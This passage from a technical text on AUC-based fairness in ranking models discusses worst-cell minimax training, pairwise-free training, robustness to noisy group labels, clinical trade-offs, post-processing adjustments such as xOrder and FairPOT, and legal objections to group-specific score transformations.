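Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax AUC Fairness*, object to conditions that cover only part of the pair matrix. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants, and both qualified women and qualified men outrank unqualified applicants of their own gender 80% of the time, but those of the other gender only 60% of the time. The within-group AUCs are equal and the xAUC gap is zero. But a qualified woman does much worse against unqualified men than against unqualified women, and if most applicants are men, most of her competitors come from the group she does worse against.

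They could have required all four cells to be equal. Instead they maximise the lowest one:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{a,b}\ \mathrm{AUC}_\theta(a,b),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. Lowering a better cell gains nothing under this rule unless it helps the worst one, whereas a penalty on gaps can reward a model for getting worse at its best cell.

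The training procedure gives each cell of the matrix a weight, which starts at the cell's share of all pairs. At each step:

1. It draws a batch of people that contains positive and negative cases from both groups, so that no cell is empty.
2. It changes the model's parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the four cells' losses.
3. It multiplies each cell's weight by $e^{\eta\times\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

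For example, suppose the four weights are 0.25 each, the losses are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, and $\eta$ is 1. The weight on the cell with loss 0.9 rises to 0.38, and the other weights fall to 0.21 each. The weight on the worst cell keeps growing until the model improves there or another cell becomes the worst.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, the bank data and a credit-card default dataset of 30,000 customers, using 25 random runs for each. They compared it with methods including Vogel's penalty on the xAUC gap. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest of the four cells by the highest, so 1 means that all four are equal.

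| Dataset | AUC, xAUC penalty | Lowest / highest cell, xAUC penalty | AUC, worst-cell training | Lowest / highest cell, worst-cell training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.894 | 0.950 | 0.901 | 0.953 |
| Bank marketing | 0.912 | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.858 |
| COMPAS | 0.738 | 0.939 | 0.741 | 0.961 |
| Credit-card default | 0.763 | 0.952 | 0.767 | 0.968 |

Worst-cell training gave more equal cells on all four datasets and a higher AUC on three. Compared with a model trained only for AUC, it kept more than 99% of the AUC on Adult and the bank data and did slightly better on the other two. That improvement may come from the experimental setup, in which every fairness method started from the AUC-trained model and trained it further. A version that forced all four cells to equal the overall AUC produced similar ratios but lost much more accuracy.

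On the Adult data, training on only the two cross-group cells brought their values together but did not reliably close the within-group difference. Training on only the two within-group cells slightly reduced both kinds of difference.

Yang and colleagues argue that maximizing the worst cell doesn't conflict with overall AUC, because overall AUC is an average of the cells and raising any cell raises the average. This holds only if the other cells stay the same. In the college example, no ranking by the entrance test can exceed 0.760 within a group, so the worst cell can't exceed 0.760 either. Ranking everyone by test result reaches that limit but lowers overall AUC from 0.805 to 0.760. The much smaller drops in these experiments are good evidence about these four datasets. Overall AUC could fall a lot more in a population with very different base rates and a weak predictor.

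### Training without pairs

Pairs are expensive. A dataset with 10,000 positive and 30,000 negative cases has 300 million of them. They are also awkward when data arrive one person at a time, because the next person may not complete a useful pair. Yao and colleagues avoid both problems with the squared loss. If $X$ and $Y$ are the scores of random members of two sets, with means $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$, then

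$$\mathrm{E}\big[(1-(X-Y))^2\big]=(1-\mu_X+\mu_Y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The right-hand side needs only the mean and variance of the scores in each set, so the computation grows with the number of people instead of the number of pairs.

The means change whenever the model changes, so the method has to estimate them during training. The variance of $X$ is the smallest value of $\mathrm{E}[(X-a)^2]$ over all numbers $a$, reached when $a$ is the mean. Similarly, $(\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2$ is the largest value of $2\alpha(\mu_X-\mu_Y)-\alpha^2$ over all $\alpha$. The training procedure treats $a$, $\alpha$ and their counterparts for the other sets as extra parameters and updates them together with the model using each new person's data.

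Yao and colleagues trained linear models and small neural networks on Adult, COMPAS and the bank data, under limits on statistical parity, on the xAUC gap and on the gap between within-group AUCs. For each limit, they varied the tolerance and plotted AUC against the gap. They compared these curves with those from Narasimhan and colleagues' constrained training, Beutel and colleagues' penalty, and Kallus and Zhou's post-training adjustment. At moderate tolerances, their method had the highest AUC for a given gap. On the bank data, it fell behind when the gap had to be very small.

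They attribute this to the squared-loss surrogate. To get a small real gap on the bank data, they had to require an extremely small gap in the surrogate, which restricted the model so much that its AUC dropped.

### Training with unreliable group labels

All these methods require each person's group during training, and records of group membership are often wrong. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) requires that no cell of the pair matrix exceed the overall AUC. Because the overall AUC is a weighted average of the cells, every cell must then equal it.

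If the group labels are wrong, a model can meet this condition on the recorded groups and break it on the true ones. Wu and colleagues prove that a true cell can exceed the overall AUC by at most the total variation distance between the recorded pairs and the true pairs, which is the share of pairs that would have to change to make the two collections match. This isn't a strong guarantee. If the groups are the same size and one label in ten is wrong at random, 19% of the pairs in a cell contain at least one wrongly labelled person, so the bound is 0.19, which is close to the whole xAUC gap on COMPAS.

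One remedy for errors in group membership is to train for the worst case. Training shifts the weights on each cell's pairs by up to the estimated error, in whatever way makes the condition hardest to meet. A model that meets the condition exactly under these weights also meets it on the true groups, provided the error estimate is large enough.

In the experiments, between 10% and 50% of the group labels were flipped, and each test was repeated three times. The gap in the table is the largest difference between any cell and the overall AUC.

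| Dataset | Labels flipped | AUC only: AUC | AUC only: gap | Worst-cell training: AUC | Worst-cell training: gap | Robust training: AUC | Robust training: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10% | 0.916 | 0.079 | 0.906 | 0.035 | 0.906 | 0.033 |
| Adult | 50% | 0.913 | 0.077 | 0.901 | 0.038 | 0.898 | 0.032 |
| Bank marketing | 10% | 0.929 | 0.157 | 0.915 | 0.125 | 0.904 | 0.088 |
| Bank marketing | 50% | 0.929 | 0.157 | 0.915 | 0.123 | 0.904 | 0.088 |
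| Credit-card default | 10% | 0.776 | 0.070 | 0.754 | 0.030 | 0.765 | 0.019 |
| Credit-card default | 50% | 0.777 | 0.072 | 0.753 | 0.027 | 0.745 | 0.024 |

Robust training had the smallest gap in every row, but the results with 50% of group labels flipped are strange. Each dataset has two groups, so flipping half the labels at random leaves them with no information about anyone's group. Worst-cell training should then have no way to find the disadvantaged group, yet on Adult it still halved the gap, and its results barely changed between 10% and 50% flipped. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than the group labels, such as differences in how the team tuned the methods or chose when to stop training. The robust method also includes a general technique that makes models less sensitive to small changes in their parameters, so its lead may not come only from its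 handling of wrong labels.

Wu and colleagues also trained detectors for deepfakes, which are fake images or videos of people. Group labels are unreliable here because a generated face has no true sex to check against. They estimated that 2% of the labels were wrong by using CLIP to count how often a picture fitted the description "a photo without a man" better than "a photo of a man", or the equivalent for women. On their main test set, a standard detector had an AUC of 0.938 and a gap of 0.030, while their version had an AUC of 0.964 and a gap of 0.009. On Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity deepfakes that neither detector had trained on, the gap fell from 0.148 to 0.073.

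### The cost in clinical models

Most of these experiments report the loss in overall AUC, which barely moves when the ranking inside a small group gets worse.

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) extended xAUC to several groups and also examined performance within each group. They trained models to predict clinical outcomes from several health-record databases, adding penalties for differences between groups in the distribution of predictions. Some penalties covered all patients, while others compared only patients with the same outcome. They repeated the experiment for different outcomes and protected attributes, with increasingly strong penalties.

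The penalties worsened several measures of performance within groups in nearly every setting. They also had inconsistent side effects on ranking and calibration, making the groups more alike on those measures in some settings and less alike in others.

These penalties are stricter than most AUC conditions because they push whole distributions together, so a limit on one gap might degrade the model less. The study still weakens the case for adding a fairness penalty to a clinical model by default. More broadly, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah object that a penalty contains no information about why the groups differ. A hospital that undertests one group and a hospital that serves a sicker group might see the same gap, and the penalty would change both models in the same way. They urge developers to study how care produces the disparity before trying to remove it from the predictions.

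### Adjusting scores after training

Retraining may be impossible if a hospital or court has bought a finished model, but post-processing can adjust the model's scores. Applying a strictly increasing function to group A's scores, such as adding a constant, preserves the order within the group and changes only the cross-group AUCs, as adding 1.5 did in the emergency room example. This kind of adjustment therefore can't fix poor ranking within a group.

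Raising A's scores pushes the two xAUCs in opposite directions, so the developer can try larger and larger increases until the xAUCs are about equal. Kallus and Zhou did something similar in each of their four datasets. They applied a logistic curve to the disadvantaged group's scores and searched for the curve that gave the smallest gap.

| Dataset | xAUC gap before | Overall AUC before | Overall AUC after |
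|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.209 | 0.743 | 0.730 |
| German credit | −0.094 | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Adult | −0.079 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| Framingham | +0.058 | 0.771 | 0.772 |

On COMPAS, the two xAUCs went from 0.604 and 0.813 to about 0.72 each. The model became about 12 percentage points less likely to rank a Black defendant who did not reoffend above a White defendant who did, and about 9 points more likely to rank a White defendant who did not reoffend above a Black defendant who did. Overall AUC fell by only 0.013.

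The German credit adjustment lowered AUC more, by 0.019, although the gap was less than half as large. That gap had a standard error of almost 0.06, so the adjustment may have lowered AUC to remove a gap that was partly due to chance. A developer should at least fit the adjustment on one sample and measure the gap on another. The AUC for Framingham rose by 0.001, which is too small to be meaningful, but an adjustment can raise AUC if the original model ranked the groups badly relative to each other. In the emergency room example, AUC rises from 0.9375 to 1.

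A logistic curve may not be flexible enough to find the best ranking. Cui and colleagues' xOrder, first published in 2021 and described further in *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment*, adjusts the ranking directly. It keeps the order within each group and searches for the way to merge the two lists that gives the highest AUC minus $\lambda$ times the gap.

The eight emergency patients make two lists of four, which can be merged in 70 ways. Each merged ranking is a path between opposite corners of a grid with A's patients along one side and B's along the other. A step along either side places that group's next patient in the ranking. Two lists of 1,000 people can be merged in far too many ways to check one by one, but their grid has only about a million points. Dynamic programming visits each point once and finds the best path to it from the best paths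 to the points just before it.

This shortcut is not exact once the gap matters, because the size of the gap depends on the whole path, and the best path to a point in the middle may not be part of the best complete path. *FairPOT* describes the search as greedy and criticises the amount of computation it needs, which grows with the product of the two groups' sizes. The merged list also covers only the people in the data, so the hospital has to interpolate a score for each new patient.

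### Moving only some of the scores

Another family of methods makes the groups' score distributions identical. They use optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another while moving it as little as possible. For scores, this amounts to matching ranks. If both groups' scores are mapped to a common target distribution, the person at the 90th percentile of A and the person at the 90th percentile of B end up with the same score. Making the distributions identical can change many people's scores a great deal and reduce accuracy.

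*FairPOT*, from a team at Duke University, transports the top fraction $\lambda$ of the disadvantaged group's scores towards the advantaged group's scores, which it leaves unchanged. With $\lambda=0$ nothing changes, and with $\lambda=1$ the whole disadvantaged group takes on the advantaged group's score distribution.

In the emergency room, A's scores are 6, 4, 3 and 1, and B's are 9, 7, 5 and 2. Matching ranks gives these results:

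| Share of A moved | A's scores afterwards | xAUC(A,B) | xAUC(B,A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 4, 3, 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Top quarter | 9, 4, 3, 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Top half | 9, 7, 3, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 9, 7, 5, 2 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the top quarter doesn't help, because the patient who scored 4 stays behind B's negative case at 5. Moving the top half corrects the error. Moving everyone also raises A's two negative cases needlessly. Real scores overlap, so raising negative cases would create new errors, and stopping partway can preserve accuracy. On synthetic, public and clinical data, the Duke team reports better combinations of AUC and xAUC gap than earlier post-processing methods achieved. AUC often fell slightly and sometimes rose.

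The method also has a version for settings where only the top of the list matters. For example, if 3% of patients have a disease, doctors might look only at the 10% with the highest scores. This version uses the partial xAUC, which compares positive cases from one group with negative cases from the other only when both people are in that top 10%.

A partial xAUC leaves out positive cases that score too low to reach the top. If the doctors in the emergency room look only at the top half, they see patients who scored 9, 7, 6 and 5. The only one from A, who scored 6 and will deteriorate, outranks B's negative case at 5, so the partial xAUC(A,B) is perfect. The calculation excludes the patient from A who scored 4, even though that low score was the original problem. Anyone who uses a partial xAUC should also check what share of each group's positive cases reaches the top.

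### Objections to separate transformations

A hospital or lender that transforms one group's scores has to know each person's group and treat people differently because of it. American laws against disparate treatment often forbid this. In employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting test scores on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which agencies reported each applicant's percentile within their own racial group. Race norming is mathematically almost the same as moving every group to a common distribution by optimal transport.

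A model can use group labels to train for fairness and then score new people without them. This avoids an explicit adjustment by group, but the model has to achieve the same effect through other inputs. For example, if it raises the scores of people who live where most of group A's members live, it also raises the scores of group B's members who live there and does nothing for group A's members who live elsewhere. This changes the order within each group, while adding the same amount to every score in a group would not.

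Another reply to the legal objection is that an unadjusted score may also treat groups differently. In the college example, the calibrated score deducts 1.386 points from every applicant in B. A law against group-specific transformations would prohibit that deduction, and ranking everyone by test result would close the xAUC gap. Here the legal objection supports the fairness condition. It counts against post-processing that adds group membership to a model that did not use it.

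The law also varies by field. The PREVENT heart equations are separate for men and women, and doctors accept this as ordinary. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score that took sex into account, reasoning that this made the score more accurate. Neither example settles whether a court would accept an adjustment that lowers overall AUC, because such an adjustment is harder to defend on grounds of accuracy than a prediction is.

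The other main objection is that adjusted scores lose their calibration, so a score of 70% no longer means a 70% chance in both groups. Kallus and Zhou note that some researchers therefore recommend leaving calibrated scores alone, to give decision-makers as much information as possible and let them weigh it themselves.

Anyone who knows a person's group and the transformation applied to it can recover the original score, because a strictly increasing function never gives two people in a group the same score unless they had the same score before. A hospital could use the adjusted score to order a queue and show doctors the calibrated probability beside it. The two numbers have to stay separate, though, because if the hospital recalibrated the adjusted scores for each group and then ranked patients by the result, it would restore the original ranking and the original gap.

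Showing both numbers makes the disagreement visible but doesn't remove it. A doctor would sometimes see a patient with a 40% risk ahead of one with a 50% risk and would have to decide whether to follow the queue. A shift of 1.5 points for one group is a single number that a hospital's ethics committee can question, change or reverse, whereas a penalty applied during training affects all the model's parameters.
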